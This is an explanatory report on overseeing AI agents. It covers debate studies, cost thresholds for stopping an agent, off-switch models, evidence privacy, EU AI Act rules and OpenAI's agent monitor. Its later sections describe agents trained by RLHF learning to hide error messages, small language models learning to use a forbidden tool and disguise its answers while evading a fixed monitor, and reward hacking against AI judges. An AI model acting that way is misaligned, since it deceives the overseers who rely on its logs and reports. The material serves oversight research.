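The judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after a debate, with an average squared error of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Always answering "50%" would give an error of 0.25, so judges who heard one adviser did worse than if they had given that answer every time.

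Whether a debate works better than a single adviser depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. The reported figures imply that judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If these rates stayed the same however often the adviser was right, a single adviser would do better than a debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. This threshold is rough, because an AI that is wrong by mistake may persuade people more or less often than one assigned to argue for a false claim. Still, a team with an accurate overseer can't assume that adding an opponent to every case will help.

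In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked whether rhetoric can sway the judge of a debate. They had AI models debate four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and chose who was guilty.

In most of the debates, either the side arguing for the truth or its opponent used one of four rhetorical techniques: building on its opening account of the facts, writing at greater length, using technical jargon or reasoning fallaciously. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used the technique (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Separate estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant.

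These results probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so readers may have responded to content as well as length.

Judges chose the right suspect 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also arise because some stories were harder than others.

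Warning the judges about rhetoric may not help much. People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% vs. 63% of the time), but they were no more accurate. Of the people who read a debate with no manipulation, 49% also reported noticing bias.

### Do the two human studies conflict?

Rahman and colleagues compare debate with a single adviser. Liu and colleagues compare debates with and without a rhetorical technique, and have no group that heard one adviser or judged without a debate. Debate can be better than a single adviser and still be open to manipulation. A shift of 8.6 points toward the wrong side could cancel most of the 10-point advantage in the COVID-19 study, but a single adviser could use the same techniques with no opponent to rebut them.

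Accuracy levels do differ. In the detective debates without manipulation, only 37 of 72 judges (51%) chose the right suspect, no better than guessing. Those cases were designed to be hard, since the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers of the story had suspected most. The judges also could not ask questions and had no prior knowledge of the case.

A third study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reports that people's accuracy on little-known scientific and technological topics rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), while a single adviser did not help. The gain is less certain than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so some of the rise could have come from guessing again. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, and with so few, the nine-point difference between their final scores could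 easily be chance.

Among the AI judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate may not help even capable judges, so a team would need to test whether it helps the judge they use.

### Choosing between no critic, one critique and a full debate

A team can do without a critic if reviewers already judge the packet about as well as the critic would, or if software can settle the disputed point. In other cases, a single critique is the best default, provided it passes the test below. The critic should quote the record and name the one step or fact that the reviewer needs to check. If the two sides can search different sources, the defender should get a chance to reply.

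A full debate takes much more of the reviewer's time. Sessions in the COVID-19 study lasted about 11 minutes, and there is little evidence that later rounds improve verdicts. A full debate makes most sense for important cases in which the reviewer needs to question both sides. Word limits and a random speaking order are easy to add, and they remove two possible advantages unrelated to the evidence.

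Elasky and colleagues recommend auditing the critic and the judge on a small set of cases with known answers before using debate more widely. For human reviewers, the test could work like this:

1. Reviewers judge the cases from the packet alone.
2. The critic judges the same cases. If it is no more accurate than the reviewers, the test can stop here.
3. Other reviewers judge the cases with the packet and one critique. Software records whether they open the step that the critique cites.
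4. In some additional cases, the critique contains a false claim that the record contradicts. Reviewers who accept it are trusting the critic instead of checking.
5. The team compares accuracy with and without the critique, separately for cases where the packet points to the right verdict and cases where it points to the wrong one.

If a critique raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, the team needs about 470 judgments made with the critique and 470 made without it for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With an AI judge, the team needs fewer cases because the judge can assess each one both ways. If the critique changes 12% of its verdicts from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, about 190 cases are enough.

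The result also shows what to fix. If the critic does no better than the reviewers, it may need access to more of the record, or to the task tracker. If reviewers don't check the critic's claims, the form can require them to open the cited step before they answer. Elasky and colleagues doubt that more rounds of argument would solve either problem.

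## Deciding the case, including when some evidence cannot be shown

Sharing evidence often leaves the AI overseer and the human reviewer with only a probability that there is a violation. For the deleted folder, that probability is 18%, given both the request and the ticket. Suppose they reach this figure before the agent deletes anything, so they can still stop it. Whether they should stop it depends on how much harm would come from blocking a permitted deletion and how much from allowing a violation.

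### When 18% is enough

Stopping the agent is a mistake if the deletion is acceptable. Call the cost of this false alarm F. Letting the agent continue is a mistake if the deletion is a violation, and the cost of this miss is M. If p is the chance of a violation, the expected costs are:

Stop: (1 − p) × F

Continue: p × M

Stopping is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If losing the folder is nine times as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, and the team should stop the agent. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%, and the team should let the agent continue. Two people can therefore agree on every fact, including the 18% estimate, and still disagree about whether to stop the agent. A team can avoid this argument by writing down the ratio of the two harms before a case comes up. It can also lower the ratio by backing up the folder, which makes a miss less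 harmful and may help more than a better estimate of p.

Other plausible weights for the ticket would have put the pooled chance at 7% or 40%. At 7%, the agent would continue even with the 10% threshold, and at 40%, the team would stop it even with the 25% threshold.

A third option, often available, is to pause the agent and ask the developer. If asking carries a loss of R and the answer settles the case, asking is the best choice when R is less than both (1 − p) × F, the expected loss from stopping, and p × M, the expected loss from continuing. With F = 1, M = 9 and R = 0.25, this holds for any p between about 3% and 75%. At 18%, the expected loss is 0.82 for stopping, 1.62 for continuing and 0.25 for asking.

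Going by their separate estimates, neither the overseer nor the reviewer would have asked a question. The overseer, at 80%, would have stopped the agent, and the reviewer, at 0.6%, would have let it continue. Each would have been too sure to think a question worth the trouble, and they needed the pooled estimate to see that it was.

### Who gets the last word

If the human reviewer and the AI overseer still disagree after exchanging evidence, the main options are to use the reviewer's estimate, the overseer's or a second human's, or to apply a default until someone finds out more.

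A human reviewer may know things that no log contains, and a team can hold a person responsible for a decision. But people tend to follow an AI's verdict even when it is wrong, as Jain and colleagues found with their fact-checkers. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A reviewer who has two minutes per case and sees the AI's verdict of "violation" before deciding may do little more than approve it.

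The AI is a reasonable final judge for the kinds of cases where tests have shown it to be more accurate than reviewers, provided it can read all the relevant evidence and somebody can easily reverse a mistake. High confidence alone is not enough, because an overseer that cannot open the task tracker may still be very confident about the folder. An overseer built on the same model as the agent may also miss the same things the agent does.

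A second human reviewer helps most when a mistake by the first would do serious harm. The AI Act requires one for systems that use faces or other biometric features to identify people at a distance. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, an organization may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

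Requiring two people to confirm a match reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their errors are independent. Both will confirm only 1% of the false matches, but at least one will reject 19% of the true ones. A team that worries more about missed violations should instead let either reviewer stop the agent.

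Two reviewers are unlikely to make independent errors when they read the same evidence packet. Suppose each misses 20% of violations, half of them because the packet leaves out the deciding item. If either reviewer can stop the agent, together they would miss 4% if their errors were independent. Instead they would miss about 11%, because neither can find what the packet lacks. The second reviewer should therefore be able to search the record without relying on the first one's packet.

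Pausing the agent leaves the decision open until somebody has looked. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, describes an OpenAI monitoring tool that can pause a long session so the user can review the case and decide whether the model should continue. This would suit the folder case, because the developer knows best whether they still need the data, and a deletion is hard to undo. Pausing works less well if the agent is halfway through moving a database, or if the tool pauses so often that users approve everything. The team also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For an irreversible action, the agent should stay paused.

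### Deferring to someone who knows less

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple mathematical model to show that always leaving the decision to a person can lead to worse outcomes when the person knows less than the AI, even if the AI has exactly the person's goals.

Garber and colleagues' model extends the earlier off-switch game, in which the human knows everything the AI knows. In that game, an AI that is unsure what the human wants does best by letting a rational human decide. In the new model, each side has information that the other lacks. The AI can act, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off.

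In one example, a human wants to delete some files, and the AI has code that might do it. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The AI knows whether the code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code, and not running it pays 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
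|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. A human with version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a human with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so the overall average payoff is 1.

The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern:

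Legacy code: (3 − 1) / 2 = 1

Modern code: (0 + 5) / 2 = 2.5

Average: (1 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.75

This is the best they can do without talking to each other. A human with version 1.0 who has to decide about every program also refuses legacy code, because only the AI can tell it apart from the modern code that crashes the computer.

If the AI can tell the human which type of code it has, even with a single word ("legacy" or "modern"), the human can run the code only where it fits. The average payoff then rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI can wait every time. Garber and colleagues prove in general that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without any loss. They also prove that if the human can pass on everything they have observed, the AI never needs to defer. A good evidence packet similarly gives a reviewer information they would otherwise lack, so less is lost by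 letting that person make the final decision.

Partial sharing has less predictable effects. In a variant with three operating system versions, when the human sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, the best plan is for the AI to wait for the human's decision on both types of code. When the human sees the full version number, the best plan is to wait on only one type and run the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the AI consults the better-informed human less. The extra detail allows a better combination of outcomes, which the human and AI can reach only if the AI sometimes acts alone.

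An AI can also wait for approval less often when it has less information, or when it can send more messages but still can't send everything it knows. In one constructed example, allowing a single additional message changes the best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting. A team therefore can't judge how well a procedure works by how often the AI asks for approval, and giving reviewers more evidence won't always make it ask more often.

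In the model, more information never lowers the best achievable payoff as long as each side draws the right conclusions from what the other does. In the file example, a human who gets a question can infer that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores such clues, much like a reader who takes an evidence packet at face value. They find cases where giving that person more information makes the result worse.

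None of this is a good reason to let an agent skip approval. In the model, the AI shares the human's goals, but people oversee AI systems partly because real ones may not. An agent with other goals could also claim that the human knew too little to decide. The model further assumes that asking has no downside, that the human is rational and that the game has only one round. Garber and colleagues add that the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about. The result about full communication carries over best to oversight, because full communication lets a person keep control without making decisions worse.

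### Reasons to withhold evidence

Sometimes the overseer isn't allowed to pass on what it has read. A log may contain a user's medical history, messages from people who never agreed to a review, a customer's unreleased code, a password or details of an unfixed security flaw.

The overseen system can also learn from evidence what the overseer notices. If a packet shows that a particular phrase set off the alarm, an agent that can read the packet may learn to avoid the phrase but continue the same behavior. This is a reason to store packets where agents can't open them, but not to keep them from the reviewer. When developers have to tell an agent that it made a mistake, they can describe the mistake without explaining how the overseer found it.

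### Who may read a conversation

Companies restrict what their own staff can see. By default, Anthropic does not let employees read conversations from its consumer products. It makes an exception if the user agrees to share a conversation when giving feedback. Otherwise, only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may read one, and only when enforcing the company's usage policy requires it.

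Some of Anthropic's business customers used to have an arrangement under which it stored none of their prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* rules that out for its most capable models, beginning with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic now keeps prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, and automated systems check them for harmful content. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work.

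By default, no employee can read this data either. Only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, and only through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated system has flagged something. A tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

A rule like this gives people and software different evidence, because the software can compare every request while people mostly see what it has flagged. The rule also makes it hard to find what the software missed. Earlier sections recommended reading a random sample of the cases an overseer had passed, but privacy rules may forbid this, and the records may be gone after 30 days. A team that can't read such a sample can use its own employees' sessions, ask some users for permission to read theirs, or plant faults in test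 cases to see whether the software catches them.

### What the EU will require, and when

The AI Act's rules on logs and human oversight, which cover "high-risk" systems, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The rules on banned practices, transparency and general-purpose models already apply.

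Even after those dates, the rules cover a high-risk system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. An agent that tidies up software projects would not normally count as high-risk, so many teams will be able to use these rules as guidance without being legally bound by them.

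Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, these systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* lists purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, but mostly leaves open what they must contain. It is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance. Their logs must include, among other things, the input data for searches that led to a match, but need not include the input for searches that found nobody. Someone with only this minimum log could recheck a match but couldn't look for people the system missed.

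The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the organization that uses the system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The organization must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires that these people be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop the system.

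None of the three articles explicitly requires the person to see the whole log. A reviewer who sees only a summary might still have all the powers on this list, but it is debatable whether they could "duly monitor" the system, as Article 14 also requires.

The 2026 regulation contains a procedure for confidential evidence, though for a different kind of dispute. A company facing a decision by the EU's AI Office may see the Office's file under terms the two negotiate, with business secrets protected. If they can't agree, the Office sets the terms, and it may still disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. A team could also name in advance who settles disputes over disclosure, preferably someone with no stake in the verdict, unlike the AI Office, which decides on access to evidence in its own investigation.

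### What a reviewer can still check

There are several ways to protect part of a record, and they leave the reviewer with very different powers:

| Method | What the reviewer can verify | What the reviewer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The wording, author, date and order of everything still visible | That the hidden parts don't change the meaning |
| Summary | Whether the summary is consistent with itself and with other evidence | Whether it is accurate and complete |
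| Cleared reviewer | Everything, if that person has time; others can check only the stated reasons | The cleared reviewer's judgment |
| Sampling | How often the procedure goes wrong | The result in any case outside the sample |

Redaction preserves the most information if software gives each hidden name its own label and uses that label everywhere. The request could read "Keep [folder A], I still need it", and the deletion command and the ticket could also refer to "[folder A]". The reviewer can then confirm that all three concern the same folder without learning its name. The reviewer can't do this if the software blacks out every name. Dates should stay visible whenever the order of events matters.

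A summary leaves out more than it seems to. If the summary reads "the user objected to the deletion", the reviewer can't tell whether the user objected before or after the deletion. A summary is safer when someone with access to the original log has compared the two and signed the summary.

Cleared reviewers are scarce, so others should send them specific questions. For the folder, the question could be "Did the developer withdraw the request after step 6?", with "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" as possible answers. The cleared reviewer should also record which steps they read, because an answer based on a search for the folder's name deserves less weight than one based on reading all 400 steps.

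Sampling can't settle an individual dispute. If a cleared reviewer opens 100 cases at random and finds three with misleading packets, the true rate is probably between 1% and 8%, but that rate isn't enough to tell whether a particular packet is misleading.

A sample can, however, show how much weight to give to evidence that nobody else may see. Suppose the developer's messages are confidential, and the overseer may report only that "a message conflicts with this deletion". In past cases that cleared reviewers opened, the overseer had made such a report in 60% of the violations and 5% of the acceptable deletions. The report is then 12 times as common among violations. For a reviewer who knows about the ticket, and if the report and the ticket are independent given the outcome, the odds become:

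1/162 × 12 = 0.074, or 6.9%

Reading the actual request would have multiplied the odds by 36 and raised the probability to 18%. With a threshold of 10%, the reviewer would stop the agent after reading the request but let it continue after reading the report, so withholding the request changes the decision even though nobody has made an error. If a cleared reviewer can confirm the message's contents, the team can use the full factor of 36 without showing the text to anyone else.

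The team would be wrong to ignore the report because the reviewer can't check it, which would leave the estimate at 0.6%, and equally wrong to treat it as proof. Without a track record of such reports, the team has no good way to choose a number between these extremes, so pausing is the better default.

### How OpenAI selects cases for people

The monitor that OpenAI uses for its own coding agents shows how few cases people may see. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) summarizes the company's account from March 2026. The monitor was built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which newer models have since overtaken, but the steps are still useful as an example:

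1. An agent finishes a session.
2. The monitor reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
3. Within 30 minutes of the end of the session, it assigns a category and a severity level.
4. If the session looks suspicious, it alerts the teams responsible for safety and security, who investigate.

In five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 set off alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level. People therefore investigated at most about one session in 10,000. The 30 minutes cover the monitor's work but not the human investigation. The monitor starts after the session ends, so it can't prevent a deletion.

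Showing people only the suspicious sessions protects employees' privacy and saves a lot of time, but it lets reviewers find false alarms much more easily than misses. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees can report only what they notice. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real use.

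### The price of a shorter packet

Even a small share of cases can take a lot of time to review. If a team has 1,000 flagged cases and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each, the total is about 333 hours. If evidence packets cut the time to 5 minutes per case, the total falls to about 83 hours.

Suppose that in 40 of the cases the packet leaves out the deciding item, and reviewers get half of these wrong. The team has saved 250 hours but made 20 wrong decisions, which is 12.5 hours saved per error. If a typical error does more harm than losing 12.5 hours of a reviewer's time, the packets are not worth using. This assumes that reviewers would have found the missing item in 20 minutes, which is optimistic for logs that take hours to read.

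The team doesn't have to choose one method for every case. It could start with the packets and give 100 of the cases a further 20 minutes each:

| Procedure | Hours | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes for every case | 333 | 0 |
| Packets only | 83 | 20 |
| Packets, then 20 more minutes for 100 cases | 117 | 8 |

If those 100 cases include 12 of the 20 errors, the extra reading takes about 2.8 hours per error avoided. Finding the last eight would mean reading the other 900 cases, which would take 37.5 hours per error.

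The result depends on choosing the right 100 cases. Good candidates are those where the reviewer answered "cannot tell", where the pooled probability is close to the threshold, or where the packet mentions a relevant source that nobody could open. The folder case meets the last condition as long as the overseer has no access to the task tracker. But some packets look complete when they aren't, so the team still needs to check full records at random, and the hours this takes count as part of the time spent using packets.

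## Training an AI on the verdicts of partly informed reviewers

A wrong verdict normally affects one case, but if a developer trains an agent on thousands of verdicts, a mistake that reviewers make regularly can shape how the agent behaves everywhere. Suppose an agent deletes a folder it was asked to keep. A reviewer who sees only the final summary approves the deletion, so training on such approvals does not penalize the agent for ignoring the request.

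Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early example from 2017. An AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, and people judged its attempts on video. They sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because this looked like a grasp.

### The true return and the believed return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs and training steers the agent toward the kind they prefer. Their model works as follows:

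1. A run s is everything that happens while the agent works. Its true return, G(s), is how good the run is by the human's own values.
2. The human sees only an observation O(s), such as a log.
3. The human forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each run that could have produced this log.
4. The human's estimate is the average true return under that belief:

G_obs(s) = sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

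5. When comparing two logs, the human usually prefers the one with the higher estimate, and does so more reliably the larger the difference.
6. Standard RLHF assumes that the human saw everything. It therefore treats G_obs as the true return and trains the agent to maximize it.

Call the agent's average true return J and the average return the human believes in J_obs. The two differ by the human's errors:

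J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Here E⁺ is the average amount by which the human overestimates runs, and E⁻ is the average amount by which the human underestimates them. An agent can therefore earn more reward by doing better work, by causing more overestimation, or by causing less underestimation.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with the truly best one. In deceptive inflation, the human overestimates the trained agent more, so it looks better. In overjustification, the human underestimates the trained agent less, but its work is worse. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

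Their theorem covers cases where RLHF rates a worse agent above the truly best one. The preferred agent must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, because its J_obs can be higher while its J is lower only if its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the behavior with the highest J_obs. It also assumes that the human chooses between logs as in steps 3 to 5. Real people are less consistent, but Lang and colleagues expect that this won't help. The theorem doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone, and it doesn't show how large the loss will be.

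It also matters that the human doesn't know how the agent tends to behave. An ideal reasoner who knew this exactly would estimate the average correctly, so J_obs would equal J. Reviewers can partly learn an agent's habits, but training keeps changing them.

### An error message that the reviewer never sees

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. A successful CUDA installation still appears in the log, but a failed one leaves the same log as if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

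Suppose the reviewer thinks that a silent log is equally likely to mean either. With a small extra penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, the returns are:

| After installing the driver | Log about CUDA | True return | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails openly | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

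Hiding a failure makes the run worse but raises the reviewer's estimate from −4 to −2. If half of all attempts succeed, the averages are:

| Agent's plan | True average | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|
| Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF would train the agent to hide errors. The difference of 1.5 between its true and believed averages is the overestimation E⁺.

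How suspicious would the reviewer have to be to prevent this? If h is the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log is silent, and r is the extra penalty for hiding one, the agent learns to hide errors whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r)

The reviewer has to be more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure when r = 1, but only 50% sure when r = 5.

Suspicion can also do harm. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, so the agent should stop after the driver, and the reviewer is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the reviewer values it at −4.4. The reviewer correctly values an open attempt at −2.5, so the agent learns to make a probably useless attempt to show that it isn't hiding anything. If the chance of success is below one third but not zero, RLHF won't teach the agent the right plan, however suspicious the reviewer is.

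### When the agent clutters the log to prove its work

In the opposite case, the default log doesn't show success, because it records only errors. An agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a package for numerical work. The agent can also produce a long log that proves the installation worked, but the human would rather not read it, so producing it carries a penalty of 1.

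With a 50% chance of success, the average returns compared with stopping after Python are:

| Agent's plan | True average | Reviewer gives silence a 10% chance of success | Reviewer gives it 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with a short log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't install | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The distrustful reviewer teaches the agent to clutter the log. The extra entries are true and even make the reviewer's estimate accurate, but the human would have been better off without them. The trusting reviewer teaches the agent not to install NumPy, because an attempt might produce a visible error, whereas this reviewer assumes the best when the log shows nothing. No level of trust in between teaches the agent to produce the short log.

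Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents on the choices of a simulated human. The agents switched between plans where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and did the same in the NumPy example with four exceptions. These results confirm the calculations, but real reviewers may form their beliefs differently from the simulated human.

### Modeling what the reviewer could not see

The proposed fix is to include the reviewer's belief in the training method. The system looks for a return function that would produce the reviewer's feedback when averaged over that belief, rather than treating the feedback as the true return.

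This recovers the true aim for NumPy. The system can infer from the distrustful reviewer's choices that they value a silent log 0.5 more than stopping after Python, and it can work out the value of stopping from other logs. If it also knows that the reviewer thought a silent log had a 10% chance of meaning success, it can correctly infer that a quiet success is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 more. The agent then learns to install NumPy with the short log.

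The feedback remains ambiguous for CUDA because a success leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both are actually worth 10 more than stopping. But if the reviewer considers them equally likely, the feedback is equally consistent with a value of 0 for a success without discarding errors and 20 for a success with errors discarded. An agent trained on those values would discard errors, and more comparisons of the same logs could not correct this.

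In general, Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines the true return, up to a constant, exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

Here im Γ contains every return function that comes from giving each state a reward, and ker B contains the functions that average to zero under the reviewer's belief for every possible log. If a nonzero function is in both, the system could add it to the true return without changing any feedback.

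They tried the repair in four simulated settings where standard RLHF had learned the wrong plan. The repair found the best plan in three, but they attribute one of these successes to luck because ambiguity remained.

The repair also requires knowing what the reviewer believed. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. But in the NumPy example, if the system assumes 20% instead of 10%, it values a quiet success at 2.5 instead of 5. A success with a long log is still worth 4, so the agent goes back to cluttering the log.

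Nobody has a probability in mind for every possible run of a 400-step session, so Lang and Forré model which features the human believes are present. In their example, a person rates code that may contain a security vulnerability. If the person misses the only vulnerability in the samples, the ratings contain no information about how much they dislike vulnerabilities. Even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities then fits the ratings perfectly.

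Adding one sample where the person notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity. If they give 1 to valid code and −4 to valid code with a vulnerability they have spotted, the system can infer that a vulnerability lowers the score by 5 and apply this to the sample where they missed it.

To correct for a vulnerability that the reviewer missed, the system has to know that it is there. An AI overseer could tell it, but then the correction depends on the overseer being right. A model of the reviewer's beliefs doesn't have to match the reviewer's own concepts exactly, as long as it can represent their values and feedback. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical.

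### When hiding information helps the human

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant with exactly the human's goals sometimes has to show the human less to get the best result. Penalizing an agent whenever it does this would therefore be too simple.

In one of their examples, a person asks for a list of the CUDA versions they can install. Only some of them work with the person's other software, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best option is to remove the incompatible ones, so that the person picks a version that works.

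Taken alone, removing versions from the list leaves the person with less information, because the full list contained more. But if they know that the assistant always removes incompatible versions, they can learn from the short list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's overall policy does not reduce the person's information, even if some of its individual actions do.

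If the assistant can freely explain which versions work, it doesn't need to hide any. But Emmons and colleagues caution that explanations take time and people may not understand them, so they expect the problem to matter even for assistants that can send text messages.

Another reason to hide information is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better option, while the full manual also gives its value. In the model, people err more often when the options look close in value. With the summary, they compare an average of 4 with 0 and earn 3.93 on average. With the manual, they earn 3.86 on average, because they choose wrongly more often when the better option is worth only 1.

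Emmons and colleagues conclude that not all interference is bad, but that real assistants may hide things for a mix of good and bad reasons. They suggest making interference visible and letting users override it. This is especially important in training, because a reviewer who sees only the short list can't tell whether the assistant removed incompatible versions or ones it had failed to install.

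### Testing the prediction on language models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained small language models on tasks where the reward depended only on the outcome. In one, the models answered questions by searching the web, but could also use a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. The table shows how often they used it:

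| Model | Before training | After training on outcomes | After training with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

After training on outcomes, the models also presented the forbidden answers as ordinary search results in 5% to 15% of cases. This strongly supports the prediction, but results were mixed on a role-playing task in which an agent with a secret goal or a past mistake had to answer a user's questions. Training on how good the replies looked raised the rate of deception from 88% to 93% for Gemma, but lowered it from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31% for the two Qwen models.

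The monitor in the last column is another AI model, which reads the full record. It names the deceptive behavior, quotes evidence and explains how the evidence shows that behavior. Software checks that the quoted text appears in the record, and a third model checks that it supports the accusation. If both checks pass, the agent loses reward and the monitor gains some.

Li and colleagues started this training with agents that had already learned to cheat. Afterward, the agents answered between 38% and 47% of the questions correctly without the tool, compared with between 16% and 33% before any training. In the role-playing task, deception fell to between 6% and 9%.

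The monitor had to keep learning too. When Li and colleagues left it unchanged during training, the agents still used the forbidden tool on 25% to 97% of the questions. An agent that tries many wordings will eventually find one that gets past a fixed monitor, and training then reinforces that wording.

Checking quotations, along with the related software checks, also cut the share of unfounded accusations that the third model accepted from about half to 2%. Without these checks, the agent kept using the tool almost every time.

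The search task suits this method well because the record includes every use of the forbidden tool. A monitor that reads the same log as the agent could find the request to keep the folder, but not the ticket. All the judges in training were AI models, so the experiment also doesn't show how human feedback would have shaped these agents.

### Training with a critic

A critic can help a judge without any training, but helping is harder when the agent learns from the judge's verdicts and can adapt to the judge's weaknesses.

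Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) uses an AI judge instead of human raters. Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

The solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, attempted competition-style math problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of "yes" votes. Both models are well behind current ones.

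In the debate version, the judge also read a short critique. The same model wrote it in a separate role and earned one minus the solver's reward, so it benefited when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that trained the solver directly on them:

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
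| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, whereas without a critic the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. This second result is more useful because a team without correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so it needs a method that doesn't get worse if training runs too long.

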